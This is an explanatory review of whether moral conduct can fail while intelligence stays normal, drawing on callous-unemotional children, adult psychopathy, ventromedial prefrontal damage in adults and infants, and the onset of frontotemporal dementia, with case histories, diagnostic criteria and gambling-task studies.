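# Moral conduct and intelligence in psychopathy, callous-unemotional children and frontal brain damage

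## What are the four conditions, and what question do they raise?

Some people score normally on intelligence tests but repeatedly treat others very badly. This combination occurs in four conditions. Children with callous-unemotional (CU) traits show little guilt or empathy and have shallow emotions. Adults with psychopathy have personalities that are persistently callous, manipulative, impulsive and antisocial. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eyes, can make a previously considerate person treat others badly. Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), a progressive brain disease that first changes personality and behaviour, can do the same.

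These conditions are puzzling because a person who can foresee what a lie will lead to, and explain why lying is wrong, would seem to have everything honesty requires. Psychologists call it a dissociation when one ability fails while another stays normal, and they use dissociations as clues to how the mind is divided. How useful these conditions are as clues depends on how far intellect stays normal in each when conduct fails, and on what exactly "conduct" means.

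### Knowing, being moved and acting

Moral knowledge is being able to say which acts are wrong and why. Moral motivation is being moved to act by that judgement, or by what happens to other people. Moral conduct is how a person treats others and whether they follow moral rules in daily life.

Any of these can fail without the others. A customer who doesn't steal only because there are cameras has the knowledge and, for now, the conduct, but not the motivation. A man with a violent temper may love his family, know that hitting them is wrong, and hit them anyway. A toddler who brings her own blanket to a crying friend is moved by his distress years before she can explain why anyone should be.

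Karcher, Hamza and Jantzi (2024), in *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk*, describe a man with bvFTD who had worked for one company for over twenty years without trouble. In his mid-forties he blackmailed a former business associate by e-mail and sent sexual advances to a woman in the sports club he chaired. He told the forensic examiners that he had known beforehand that his acts were illegal and had put short-term profit first. The examiners concluded that emotional blunting had made him indifferent to the risks. On this account, he acted despite knowing that what he did was illegal. However, this is a single case, and the examiners saw him a year after the acts, when he already had memory problems, so his report of what he had known deserves some caution.

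Researchers can test moral knowledge with interviews and questionnaires, and learn about conduct from court files and relatives' reports. But they have to infer motivation, for instance from what people give up for others or how much their skin sweats when they see someone in pain.

### How clinicians identify each condition

CU traits are not a diagnosis in their own right. In DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, they appear as a "specifier", an extra label for some children with conduct disorder. Conduct disorder itself requires at least three of fifteen behaviours within a year, a list that runs from fire-setting and cruelty to truancy. SAMHSA's *DSM-5 Changes* (2016), a guide from the US government's mental health agency, gives the wording of the specifier, "with limited prosocial emotions". The child must show at least two of these features, for at least twelve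 months and in more than one relationship and setting:

- lack of remorse or guilt
- callous lack of empathy
- unconcern about poor performance at school or in other important activities
- shallow or deficient emotion

Any two of the criteria are enough, so a child could qualify by not caring about schoolwork and showing only superficial emotion, without meeting the criteria for guilt or empathy.

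Most research uses a questionnaire instead, the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits (ICU). According to Louisiana State University's *Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits (ICU)* page, it comes in versions for parents, teachers and the young people themselves. It has 24 items, six for each of the four features, and raters score each item from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 72. Kemp, Frick and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Developing Cutoff Scores for the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits (ICU)* that the ICU lacks a well-validated cut-off. They cite a review of studies that tried to approximate the specifier with four of the items. The share of youths above the cut-off ranged from 6% (young people referred to clinics, rating themselves) to 77% (young people in detention, rated by their parents), so two studies of "callous children" may have looked at quite different children.

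The review *Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct* reports that about 2% of children in the community have conduct disorder, and that 32% to 46% of those children score high on callous-unemotional (CU) traits, compared with 2.9% to 7% of children without the disorder. Because about fifty times as many children don't have the disorder as do, most high scorers don't have it. CU traits raise the odds of seriously bad conduct, but a child can have them without behaving that way. Researchers can identify the traits from age two, according to *Conduct problems and callous‐unemotional traits in pre‐schoolers* (Perrone, Bauer and colleagues, 2026). In that study's Brazilian cohort, a cut-off chosen to predict later behaviour disorders placed 31% of four-year-olds in the high group, far more than any clinician would diagnose.

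The standard instrument for assessing adult psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, say the usual threshold is 30 out of 40, though some researchers treat 25 as a sign of subclinical psychopathy.

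Hare's items fall into two broad factors. Factor 1 is interpersonal and affective: glib charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, shallow emotion, and a lack of remorse, empathy and responsibility for one's own acts. Factor 2 is impulsive and antisocial, and includes a constant need for stimulation, poor self-control, irresponsibility, behaviour problems in childhood and juvenile crime. The traditional Factor 1 has eight items and contributes at most 16 points, so nobody can reach the threshold of 30 on coldness alone. A thoroughly callous person with an orderly life and a clean record falls well short. Someone with a chaotic life and many convictions can reach 30 with only a moderate score on callousness. When a study reports a result about "psychopaths", it therefore matters a good deal which factor accounts for it.

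Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults and found a psychopathy prevalence of 4.5% across all instruments, but only 1.2% with the PCL-R. Among prisoners, up to a quarter may have psychopathy. It has no date of onset, and some of the points on the PCL-R are for childhood behavior. Kemp and colleagues describe CU traits as the emotional side of the same construct, seen earlier in life.

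Damage to the vmPFC is a different sort of category, because a brain scan establishes it and behaviour plays no part in the definition. Schneider and Koenigs, in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, list the usual causes: surgery for tumours (often meningiomas, which grow from the brain's lining), burst aneurysms, strokes and head injuries. They also warn that the vmPFC has no sharp borders. Two patients in the same study can therefore have injuries that only partly overlap.

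The behavioural outcome is called acquired sociopathy, a lasting failure of social and moral conduct after brain damage in a previously normal person. de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues (2019), in *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, searched the literature up to April 2018 and found 85 cases, a number they call surprisingly small for so long a record. The injuries occurred at ages ranging from before birth to 71. Because the search selected people for their bad behaviour, it cannot show how often vmPFC damage leads to acquired sociopathy. The site of damage also matches behaviour only loosely, since the same review notes patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes and no sociopathy, and others whose conduct collapsed after damage elsewhere in the brain.

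Neurologists diagnose bvFTD using criteria that an international group agreed in 2011. *Fourteen years later* (Piguet, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) lists the six core features. Five concern behaviour: disinhibition, apathy, loss of sympathy or empathy, compulsive habits, and changes in eating such as bingeing. The sixth is a cognitive profile in which planning and mental control are impaired but memory for events and spatial ability are relatively preserved. The diagnosis is "possible" when a patient has three of the six features. It becomes "probable" when daily functioning has also declined and a scan shows typical brain changes, and "definite" when a doctor has found the disease in brain tissue or identified a causative mutation.

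Piguet and colleagues followed 110 patients with probable bvFTD in Sydney, whose symptoms had begun at 58 on average, with a range from 32 to 75. Of these patients, 89% were apathetic and 83% had lost empathy, but only 14.5% fitted the cognitive profile. The rest had not necessarily kept their intellect, because a patient whose memory has also gone does not meet the criterion.

The disease is rare. Urso, Giannoni-Luza and colleagues (2025), in *Incidence and Prevalence of Frontotemporal Dementia*, estimate 9.7 cases of bvFTD per 100,000 people, with a confidence interval from 2.9 to 32.7. Their estimate for all frontotemporal dementia, which includes bvFTD, is slightly lower at 9.2, so these estimates are rough. About half of patients first receive a psychiatric diagnosis, and the correct one takes five or six years on average.

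### What an IQ score covers

Most of these studies measure intelligence with a standard battery such as the Wechsler scales. The person taking the test defines words, answers general knowledge questions, solves visual puzzles, repeats strings of digits backwards, and copies or matches simple symbols at speed. The publisher scales the results so that the average for a person's age is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The scores are reliable and predict success at school and in many jobs.

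In an IQ test, the examiner sets each problem, and most problems have a right answer. Each takes minutes at most, and nothing the test-taker cares about depends on the result. The examiner has already decided what is worth doing, whereas in ordinary life people must repeatedly decide that for themselves. IQ tests therefore barely measure valuation, the process by which the brain assigns worth to options and outcomes. Some Wechsler items do ask about social rules and the reasons for them, but a good answer shows moral knowledge, so a person with no moral motivation can still earn the points.

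Neuropsychologists encountered this limit in patients whose lives were in ruins but who kept passing their tests. Schneider and Koenigs describe how researchers responded with less structured tasks, such as the multiple errands test, in which people complete a list of errands in a shopping centre. Three patients with frontal damage, not confined to the vmPFC, did the errands inefficiently and broke the rules. A later study linked the difficulty to the vmPFC specifically. Someone with a normal IQ can therefore have real losses in capabilities, in the broad sense of everything an agent can do to reach its goals. Whether psychopathic adults and callous children have normal IQs, as traditionally believed, is a separate question, and the data on it are less clear.

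### From Phineas Gage to "pseudopsychopathy"

Histories of the subject usually start with Phineas Gage, the foreman of a railway crew in Vermont. In September 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod more than a metre long through his head, and he survived. Twenty years later his doctor, John Harlow, reported that Gage had been balanced and capable before the accident but had become fitful, profane and obstinate, so changed that his friends said he was "no longer Gage".

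The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nearly all the evidence about Gage's character comes from Harlow's short description, which appeared eight years after Gage's death. No one had tested him or examined his brain. Harlow also likened Gage's intellectual capacity to a child's, so he was not describing an intact intellect. The historian of psychology Malcolm Macmillan has shown that later writers added vices to the story that no record supports. Gage also spent years driving stagecoaches in Chile, work that requires punctuality, self-control and some tact with passengers. He may well have changed after the accident and then largely recovered.

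The idea of a good mind with something missing owes more to the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, author of *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). Cleckley distinguished psychopaths from ordinary criminals, and some of his psychopaths never broke the law. As Sanz-García and colleagues summarise him, psychopaths had little emotion (no remorse, no shame, no capacity for love) but seemed normal, with charm, rational thought and good "intelligence".

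Hare drew on Cleckley's description of psychopathy for his checklist, the PCL-R, but he developed it in prisons and gave crime more weight. He also included no item for intelligence. Cleckley had made good intelligence part of his description, and people chosen partly for being bright cannot show that psychopathy spares the intellect. Researchers who use the PCL-R can at least investigate whether it does.

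The neurological and psychiatric lines of research met in 1975, when Dietrich Blumer and Frank Benson described several patients whose personalities had changed after damage to the lower prefrontal cortex. According to Schneider and Koenigs, these patients were apathetic, irritable, disinhibited and brash, and their work and private lives suffered, yet standard tests found little or no intellectual deficit that could explain their poor judgement. Blumer and Benson called the condition "pseudopsychopathy". Ten years later, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described patient EVR, whose case was better documented, and they coined the term "acquired sociopathy" for the condition.

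The prefix "pseudo" was apt because acquired sociopathy, as De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues define it, overlaps broadly with Hare's Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial factor, but not necessarily with Factor 1. An injury can make a patient reckless and unreliable without making them cold and manipulative.

### Two hypotheses

One way to read all this is that values come with learning. A child who finds out how other people work, what hurts them and what they do in return, picks up concern for them along the way, much as she picks up grammar. If so, moral conduct should fail mainly where the intellect is weak or the upbringing taught the wrong lessons. The rival hypothesis is that values depend on machinery of their own, such as a capacity to find another person's distress unpleasant, and that this machinery can be missing while the intellect grows normally around the gap. (A similar disagreement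 runs through the debate on whether AI systems will acquire good values as they become more capable.)

The four conditions are not equally useful for choosing between the hypotheses. EVR and most people with bvFTD learned their morals with a healthy brain, and their conduct deteriorated decades later. Their cases can show that maintaining decent behaviour takes something besides intellect, but not how people acquire values, and any moral knowledge they still have may be left over from before. Callous children, psychopathic adults and the few people who suffered frontal damage in infancy never had that healthy start. They are the better test, provided that their intelligence is normal and that nobody taught them to be callous. Wolters, Eichler and Kratz (2026), in *Validation of the Clinical Assessment of Prosocial Emotions (CAPE)*, give a reason to doubt the second assumption. In some children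 the traits seem to be a way of surviving abuse, and those children tend to be anxious. The first hypothesis can explain these children fairly easily, but it has more trouble explaining a bright, calm child from a kind home who feels no guilt.

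## What does damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex change, in adults and in infants?

Damage to the vmPFC usually happens at a known time, such as when an artery bursts or a surgeon removes a tumour, so the family can compare what the person was like before and after. Most patients are adults when it happens, but a few were babies or toddlers who had not yet learned how to treat other people.

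### Patient EVR

Eslinger and Damasio's patient EVR had above-average memory and superior measured intelligence, which means 120 or above on the Wechsler scales, a score about one adult in eleven reaches. Schneider and Koenigs report that he did as well as healthy people or better on virtually every conventional test of language, attention and executive function (planning, switching between tasks, holding back a wrong response). He did so well that some people thought he was faking an illness.

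One patient had been the comptroller of a house-building firm. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, describe him as happily married, a father of two and a leader in his community. At 35 he had an operation to remove a large meningioma, which left him with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. Afterwards he was too disorganised and unreliable to keep a job. He went into a risky business with a partner of doubtful reputation and went bankrupt. His marriage broke down, he quickly remarried, and that marriage failed too. Eventually he moved in with his parents. He also had trouble with small decisions, and according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant. Eight years after the operation he had not improved.

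The choice of restaurant affected only EVR's own interests. He doesn't seem to have been cruel, and he hurt his family mainly by running his life so badly. Any account of what he lost therefore has to cover ordinary choices as well as moral ones.

Studies of more patients found much the same pattern as in him. Iowa neurologists reviewed 70 patients who had had meningiomas removed, some involving the vmPFC and some elsewhere. Twenty of them had taken cognitive tests both before and after surgery, and their basic cognitive abilities had not changed. In another Iowa study, people who knew the patients rated how their personalities had changed. All seven patients with damage to the vmPFC on both sides had duller emotions, made poor decisions (especially about other people), struggled to pursue goals and had strikingly little insight into these problems.

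### From errands to card decks

In the multiple errands test, the shopping-centre task that exposed some of these difficulties, patients decide what to do next without an examiner's direction. Researchers later built other tasks of this kind. Patients with vmPFC damage had trouble devising a workable plan for saving money. They took longer than healthy people to search for an apartment and found fewer suitable ones. They also came up with fewer workable ways to handle an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay.

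Tasks like these resemble everyday life, but it is hard to tell why someone fails them. A person might choose a bad apartment because they forgot the criteria, couldn't think of alternatives, or didn't much care where they lived. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa wanted a simpler task, and in 1994 they published the Iowa Gambling Task.

The player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some cards also carry a penalty. The player knows neither the payoffs nor when the game will end. In the original version the decks worked out as follows:

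| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties in every ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

On average, a card from A or B costs the player $25 and a card from C or D earns $25. Someone who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, which is more than the loan, while someone who chose at random would roughly break even. But A and B pay twice as much on each card, so they look better until the penalties add up.

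Healthy players try all four decks, often favour A and B for a while, and then drift towards C and D. Patients with vmPFC damage keep returning to A and B. Later researchers replicated this result, and patients who took the test again after a delay still did badly.

In a follow-up published in 1997, Bechara's team attached electrodes to the hands of ten healthy players and six patients to measure skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. After a few losses, the healthy players began to sweat just before they reached for a bad deck, and this started before they could say which decks were bad. The patients never developed the response. The researchers also stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they thought was going on. Three healthy players never worked out which decks were bad but still chose well, while three patients did work it out and kept drawing from the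 bad decks.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When something goes badly, the body reacts with a faster heartbeat, sweaty palms and a tight stomach. The vmPFC links that reaction to the kind of situation that led to it. When a similar option comes up later, the vmPFC partly reactivates the bodily state, and the person gets an unpleasant feeling about the option before thinking it through. They can then discard it and reason about the few that remain. A patient without these markers still has all the facts but no feeling about any of the options. He may take whatever gives an immediate reward, or spend two hours comparing restaurants.

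*Impaired social response reversal* (Blair and Cipolotti, 2000) recounts that patients with vmPFC damage showed no skin response when they simply looked at scenes of disaster, mutilation or nudity, but did respond when researchers asked them to describe the scenes. So these patients can still have the bodily reaction, but only when prompted.

The main objection to the hypothesis is that players know more than it assumes. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked healthy players much more specific questions, such as how much they expected to win from each deck. Players who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better. If so, their choices can be explained without an unconscious bodily warning. They may have sweated because they knew they were about to take a risk. This objection doesn't explain the patients' choices, however, since some of them knew which decks were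 bad and chose them anyway.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered a different explanation of the patients' failure. In the original game, the heavy penalty in deck B first appears on the ninth card, so players learn that B is a good deck and then have to unlearn it. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with vmPFC damage did as well as healthy people. Patients with damage higher up and further out in the frontal lobes still did badly, probably because their executive function was weaker. On this evidence, vmPFC patients have difficulty revising values they have already learned, and the sweating may have little to do with their failure. The somatic marker hypothesis is much less well established than the bad choices it was meant to explain.

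### Unstable preferences

Fellows and Farah's result fits other research on valuation, which Schneider and Koenigs review. In reversal learning, a player learns that one picture wins and another loses, and then the researchers swap the two without warning. Patients with vmPFC damage are slow to change their choices. They also fail to adjust when the outcome stays the same but its worth to them changes. In one experiment, they kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it, while other people switched.

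Even the simple preferences of patients with vmPFC damage are less consistent. Researchers asked people to choose between pairs of foods, colours or famous people. Anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should also prefer tea to juice, but the patients broke this kind of rule more often than others. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea could lose money by paying a little for each swap until he has the drink he started with.

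People with ventromedial prefrontal damage also discount delayed rewards more steeply than other people do. When researchers ask them to imagine events in their own future, they think of events closer to the present.

The damage doesn't impair every kind of choice, though. Patients had difficulty learning which of two decks was more profitable, but no difficulty learning which of two hand movements was. They seem to have lost some ability to keep track of what objects are worth.

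None of these tasks involves morality. On their own, the results would suggest that vmPFC damage disturbs valuation in general, and that patients treat others badly for the same reason that they choose bad decks.

### What other people's interests are worth

Experiments with money suggest that vmPFC damage may also make patients less generous, less trustworthy and less prone to guilt (earlier work cited in Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024, *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*).

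The guilt result comes from a formal model. Economists suppose that people care about their own payoff and also dislike unequal outcomes, so that the worth of an outcome to a player is

worth = own payoff − α × (how far the other player is ahead) − β × (how far this player is ahead)

Here α measures envy and β measures guilt. Suppose a player has $10 and may share it with a stranger. If β is 0.6, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and an even split is worth 5, so the player shares. If β is 0.2, keeping everything is worth 8, so the player keeps it. Six patients with vmPFC damage played several games like this, and their choices fitted an unusually low β. They had normal expectations of what the other players would do, and their choices were no more erratic than other people's. "Guilt" is only a label for β, which the researchers inferred from what people gave away, without measuring what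 they felt.

In another experiment, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy, then divided money with a partner. Scheffer and colleagues report that healthy people gave more to partners they believed were suffering, but patients with vmPFC damage did not.

Lockwood and colleagues point out that giving money away in games of this kind also means losing it, so a patient who gives little may simply care more about money, rather than less about other people. To separate the two possibilities, they tested how much physical effort participants would make for a reward. Each participant first squeezed a handle as hard as possible, so that the researchers could scale the task to that person's strength. On every trial, the participant could then rest for one credit or squeeze at between 30% and 70% of their maximum for two to ten credits, which were later converted into real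 money. The participant kept the reward on half the trials, and on the other half it went to a stranger, whom they had met at the start without learning who it was.

The team tested 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. This is a large sample for such research, which often uses groups of fewer than ten. The vmPFC patients earned about as much as the other groups when they worked for themselves, but about a quarter less than either when they worked for the stranger. Sometimes they agreed to help and then didn't squeeze hard enough. They succeeded on 95% of their attempts for themselves but only 87% of those for the stranger, while healthy people succeeded on about 97% of both.

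The choices fitted a simple formula, in which effort lowers the worth of a reward:

worth = reward − K × effort²

K measures how steeply effort reduces the value of a reward to a person. For example, if the reward is 6 credits and the effort level is 4, a K of 0.2 makes the offer worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, which is better than resting for one credit. A K of 0.4 makes it worth 6 − 6.4 = −0.4, so the person rests. Patients with vmPFC damage had a K about twice as high as patients with damage elsewhere when a stranger would benefit, but the two groups had the same K when the reward was for themselves.

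This is good evidence that vmPFC damage can weaken moral motivation without making people generally lazy or greedy. The groups did not differ in apathy or cognitive ability. People in every group were more willing to work for themselves than for the stranger. The patients' loss was only partial, since they still did a good deal of work for someone whose name and face they didn't know.

The location of their injuries within the region also mattered. Patients with damage on the inner surface, where the two halves of the brain face each other, were less willing to help, while those with damage further to the side were more willing to help than other vmPFC patients. Two people with vmPFC damage may therefore have changed in opposite directions, which may explain some of the conflicts in the literature. Schneider and Koenigs suggest a similar explanation for conflicting findings on regret. After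 a losing gamble, patients felt less regret than normal in one study and a normal amount in another, perhaps because the damage in the first study extended further sideways.

Scheffer and colleagues found no sign that patients with vmPFC damage avoid empathy more than other people, although they had expected it. Participants saw photographs of child refugees and chose between a deck that asked them to focus on the child's feelings and one that asked them to describe the child's appearance. The 13 patients with vmPFC damage chose the feelings deck 47% of the time, patients with other brain damage 44%, and healthy people 37%. These differences could be due to chance, and with groups this small the researchers could have detected only a fairly large one. Choosing the feelings deck helps nobody and takes no physical work, so patients may be as ready as anyone to think about what a child feels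 and still be less inclined to exert themselves for a stranger, as Lockwood and colleagues found.

### Is "sociopathy" the right word?

De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues define sociopathy as a lasting and pervasive pattern of violating the rights of others. Most people who suffer vmPFC damage as adults don't fit that description. In 1999 the Iowa team wrote that the more than 25 adult-onset patients they had studied generally did not steal, attack people or destroy property. The patients were impulsive and could easily let others down, but they harmed themselves more often than they harmed others.

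A later Iowa study tested directly whether patients with vmPFC damage have psychopathic traits. Both the patients and people who knew them well filled in questionnaires, because the patients had little insight into themselves. On both sets of questionnaires, which covered a wide range of traits, the patients did not score significantly higher than healthy people or patients with other brain damage, except that they scored higher than the healthy group on fearlessness. Modest differences can go undetected in small groups, but if vmPFC damage regularly produced the coldness and manipulation of Hare's Factor 1, people close to the patients should have noticed it.

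The fearlessness may be real. Buades-Rotger, Solbakk and colleagues (2021), in *Patients with Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions Show an Implicit Approach Bias to Angry Faces*, asked 13 patients and 31 healthy people to push or pull a joystick when they saw faces. In such tasks, pulling counts as approach and pushing as avoidance. The patients were biased towards approaching angry faces. Someone who isn't deterred by an angry face may well get into quarrels without wishing anyone harm.

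Some patients become seriously antisocial. One man among the 85 cases that de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues collected had behaved excellently before his injury. Afterwards the police arrested him twice for robbery, and he was indifferent to the disgrace and discomfort of prison. But there are reasons to doubt that vmPFC damage alone explains such changes. Of the 85 patients, 68 were men, and 37 had damage on only one side of the brain. In men, sociopathy was associated with damage to the right hemisphere, while most of the women had damage on both sides. Other people with frontal damage carried on with their work and social lives much as before, and a few were better off. Something about the person, or about the exact site of the injury, must make a large difference.

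### The violent patient J.S.

Blair and Cipolotti's patient J.S. comes much closer to the popular idea of a sociopath. He was a 56-year-old electrical engineer, and a relative described him as quiet, rather withdrawn and never aggressive. In November 1996 he arrived at hospital unconscious, with an injury to the right side of his forehead. When he regained consciousness, he assaulted and wounded a member of staff and threw furniture at people. He once pushed a patient around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. He never expressed regret about the nurses he hit, and justified his outbursts by complaining that people were too slow.

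After his injury, J.S. had a verbal IQ of 98 and a non-verbal IQ of 92. Both are normal, but apparently well below his earlier level, since his performance on a reading test suggested that his IQ had been about 123. Psychologists estimate earlier IQ from reading because the ability to read often survives brain damage. J.S. also had trouble naming objects and failed several tests of executive function.

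Blair and Cipolotti compared him with C.L.A., another patient with severe executive problems, whose verbal IQ of 96 was also well below an estimated earlier IQ of 117. C.L.A.'s social behaviour was normal, so a fall in IQ of that size doesn't by itself make someone violent.

The two men also played a version of the gambling task. J.S., who had attacked nurses, took only 24 of his 100 cards from the losing decks, as a healthy player might. C.L.A., who was well behaved, took 95, including 82 from a single deck. This double dissociation suggests that the ability the task measures can't be what keeps people from violence.

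J.S. had trouble identifying other people's negative emotions, above all anger. He recognised 4 of 20 disgusted faces and 9 of 20 angry ones. In short stories, he could usually tell when a character would be happy or sad, but he missed the anger in all ten stories about it and the embarrassment in all twenty about that. He noticed 1 of 11 violations that would annoy other people, although he knew society's formal rules. Blair and Cipolotti propose that healthy people hold back from many acts because they expect an angry reaction, and that J.S. no longer had this expectation.

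They think EVR's bankruptcy more likely came from a general problem with planning. If they are right, "acquired sociopathy" covers at least two different impairments. But J.S. almost certainly also had damage to his left amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe that helps people learn what to fear. That injury may have contributed as much to his violence as the frontal one did.

The same researchers tested five psychopathic prisoners who, unlike J.S., recognised facial expressions normally. Psychopaths also commonly use violence to get something, whereas J.S. usually lashed out when someone interrupted his routine. Another difference is that psychopathic traits emerge in childhood and adolescence, without gross brain damage (*Pseudopsychopathy*, 2006). People who suffered frontal injuries as infants are closer to this pattern, because they too grew up with the problem.

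### Damage in infancy

In 1999 the Iowa team described a 20-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and she seemed to recover fully within days. By the age of three, neither scolding nor physical punishment had much effect on her. Her teachers thought her intelligent, but she routinely failed to finish her work. As a teenager she stole from her family and other children, shoplifted, lied constantly and attacked people, and she never expressed guilt. She became pregnant at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs.

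Surgeons had removed a tumour from the man's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. He wasn't an especially disruptive child, though by nine he lacked motivation and had occasional outbursts of anger. After he finished high school his behaviour deteriorated, perhaps because nobody was organising his days any more. He ran up debts, stole clumsily, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them. He fathered a child and neglected his obligations to it. Like the woman, he showed no remorse.

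Both patients had stable homes and college-educated parents who put a lot of time into raising them. Their siblings were well adjusted. On the reported Wechsler subtests, both scored between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which is in the normal range. They failed the gambling task just as patients injured in adulthood do, and they did not sweat before choosing a bad deck. Both also had some intellectual impairment, doing badly on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead.

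The man and woman differed most from patients whose brain damage occurred in adulthood in their moral reasoning. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg devised interviews about moral dilemmas and graded the answers by stage. In the earliest stages, which he called preconventional, people judge acts mainly by whether they will bring punishment. Most people leave these stages by early adolescence. The man and woman still reasoned this way, at a level typical of ten-year-olds, whereas EVR scored normally on a Kohlberg interview.

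The Iowa team inferred that the two may never have learned what EVR had learned but failed to use. They suggested that if the damaged region regulates how reward and punishment affect a person, a child without it would have trouble learning anything that parents teach by those means. Their brains also did not compensate much for the damage. Children who lose language areas at a similar age, or even the whole surface of the left hemisphere, seem to have milder problems with language than these two had with conduct.

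Two earlier cases are similar but less clear-cut. *The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) describes G.K., who had bleeding around the brain in his first week of life. Over ten years he was admitted to psychiatric hospitals 27 times and went to prison eight times, on charges that included assault, forgery and theft. Once, after a ward attendant had restricted him for bad behaviour, he got out of the locked unit, scratched the attendant's car with broken glass and signed his own name, then denied having done it. His IQ was 96. Four of his five younger brothers had college degrees, and one was a lawyer.

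The other patient, M.H., was developing normally until a car hit her at the age of four. She later threatened her family with a knife and badly neglected her baby. Her IQ was 78, so she isn't an example of bad conduct with normal intelligence. Both patients also struggled with non-moral reasoning. Neither could work out why some plants were healthy and others dying, which required separating the effect of plant food from the effects of water and leaf lotion. Only 15% of middle-class sixth graders do as badly. Another test used directions for a lost driver that contained four ambiguities. G.K. spotted two and M.H. none.

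Both considered Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma, in which a man could steal a drug to save his dying wife. M.H. thought only of the punishment Heinz might suffer. G.K. gave a more mature answer, that Heinz should steal the drug because human life matters more than money. Yet after G.K. had made a vulnerable woman pregnant, his main concern was whether her father would kill him. G.K. had evidently learned some moral knowledge, at least enough to discuss someone else's problem. This counts against the idea that children with such damage can't learn any.

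Price and colleagues also cite the case of a man whom Ackerly and Benton described in 1948. He had suffered damage to both frontal lobes at about age three and had an IQ of 92. He didn't learn from experience, had little insight and lived in the present. Fifteen years later his behaviour was the same.

*Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes an older child, a well-mannered boy and excellent student who was nine when an iron bar sprang back from a sawmill machine and fractured his skull. He became disobedient and quarrelsome, and his behaviour grew worse with age. At 40 he was a civil servant who had attacked his friends over trifles. But after he punched his teenage son in front of the son's friends, he had suicidal thoughts, a reaction hard to imagine in either of the Iowa patients. Perhaps nine years of normal development had given him something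 they lacked, though a single case can't establish that.

In a larger study published in 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas, Daniel Tranel and their colleagues gave people simple hypothetical scenarios in which someone could benefit by breaking a moral rule or physically hurting another person. Patients who suffered vmPFC damage while growing up endorsed the selfish act more often than comparison participants did, and so did people with psychopathy. Patients who suffered the damage as adults rejected the selfish act, as healthy people do. In a 2014 University of Iowa news release, Tranel cautioned that the typical psychopath's brain looks entirely normal on a CT or MRI scan. The similar answers therefore don't show that psychopaths have an injury in the same place.

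### Learning values and acting on them

Early and late injuries may differ in their effects because children need the vmPFC to acquire values, while adults need it to act on them. But the difference could also come from how the cases were found, since doctors and researchers noticed most of the early ones because of bad behaviour. At least 18 of the 85 patients in the survey by de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues had damage dating from before the age of five, but a search for antisocial patients would miss any child with a similar injury who grew up decent.

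The injuries also varied a good deal. G.K.'s reached from the surface of both frontal lobes deep into the brain, and the Iowa man's extended well beyond the vmPFC. Some of these patients also reasoned poorly about plants and puzzles, so their immature moral reasoning may partly reflect poor reasoning in general. Although they had the same parents as their well-behaved siblings, their upbringing may have differed, because parents and teachers treat a child differently when she ignores punishment, and other children may avoid her.

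Even so, the woman injured at 15 months is hard to explain if values simply come with learning, because she had a normal intellect, attentive parents and years of schooling. But she may not have lacked anything specifically moral. At three she already ignored punishment, and at 20 she couldn't learn to avoid a losing deck. A child who doesn't much mind praise or blame may still learn vocabulary and arithmetic, but not learn to care whether she has hurt a friend. To test this, researchers would have to follow infants from the time they are injured, including those who never get into trouble, and measure early on how they respond to punishment, to reward and to another child's distress.

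## Does frontotemporal dementia take moral conduct and leave the intellect?

A stroke or an operation damages the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) once, whereas the damage in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) spreads for years. Relatives often notice a change in how the person treats them well before anyone suspects dementia, and researchers have also used the disease to test whether conduct can fail while intellect stays normal. But intellect declines too, which makes the results harder to interpret.

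### Why conduct changes before memory

Frontotemporal dementia begins at the front of the brain. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a review of 17 studies by Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026), names the vmPFC, the amygdala, the front of the temporal lobes and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex that helps people sense the state of their own bodies. Several of these regions belong to the salience network, which helps people notice what matters at the moment, such as a friend's hurt expression. The disease also disturbs the default mode network, which people use to think about themselves and other minds. Regions further back are relatively spared at first.

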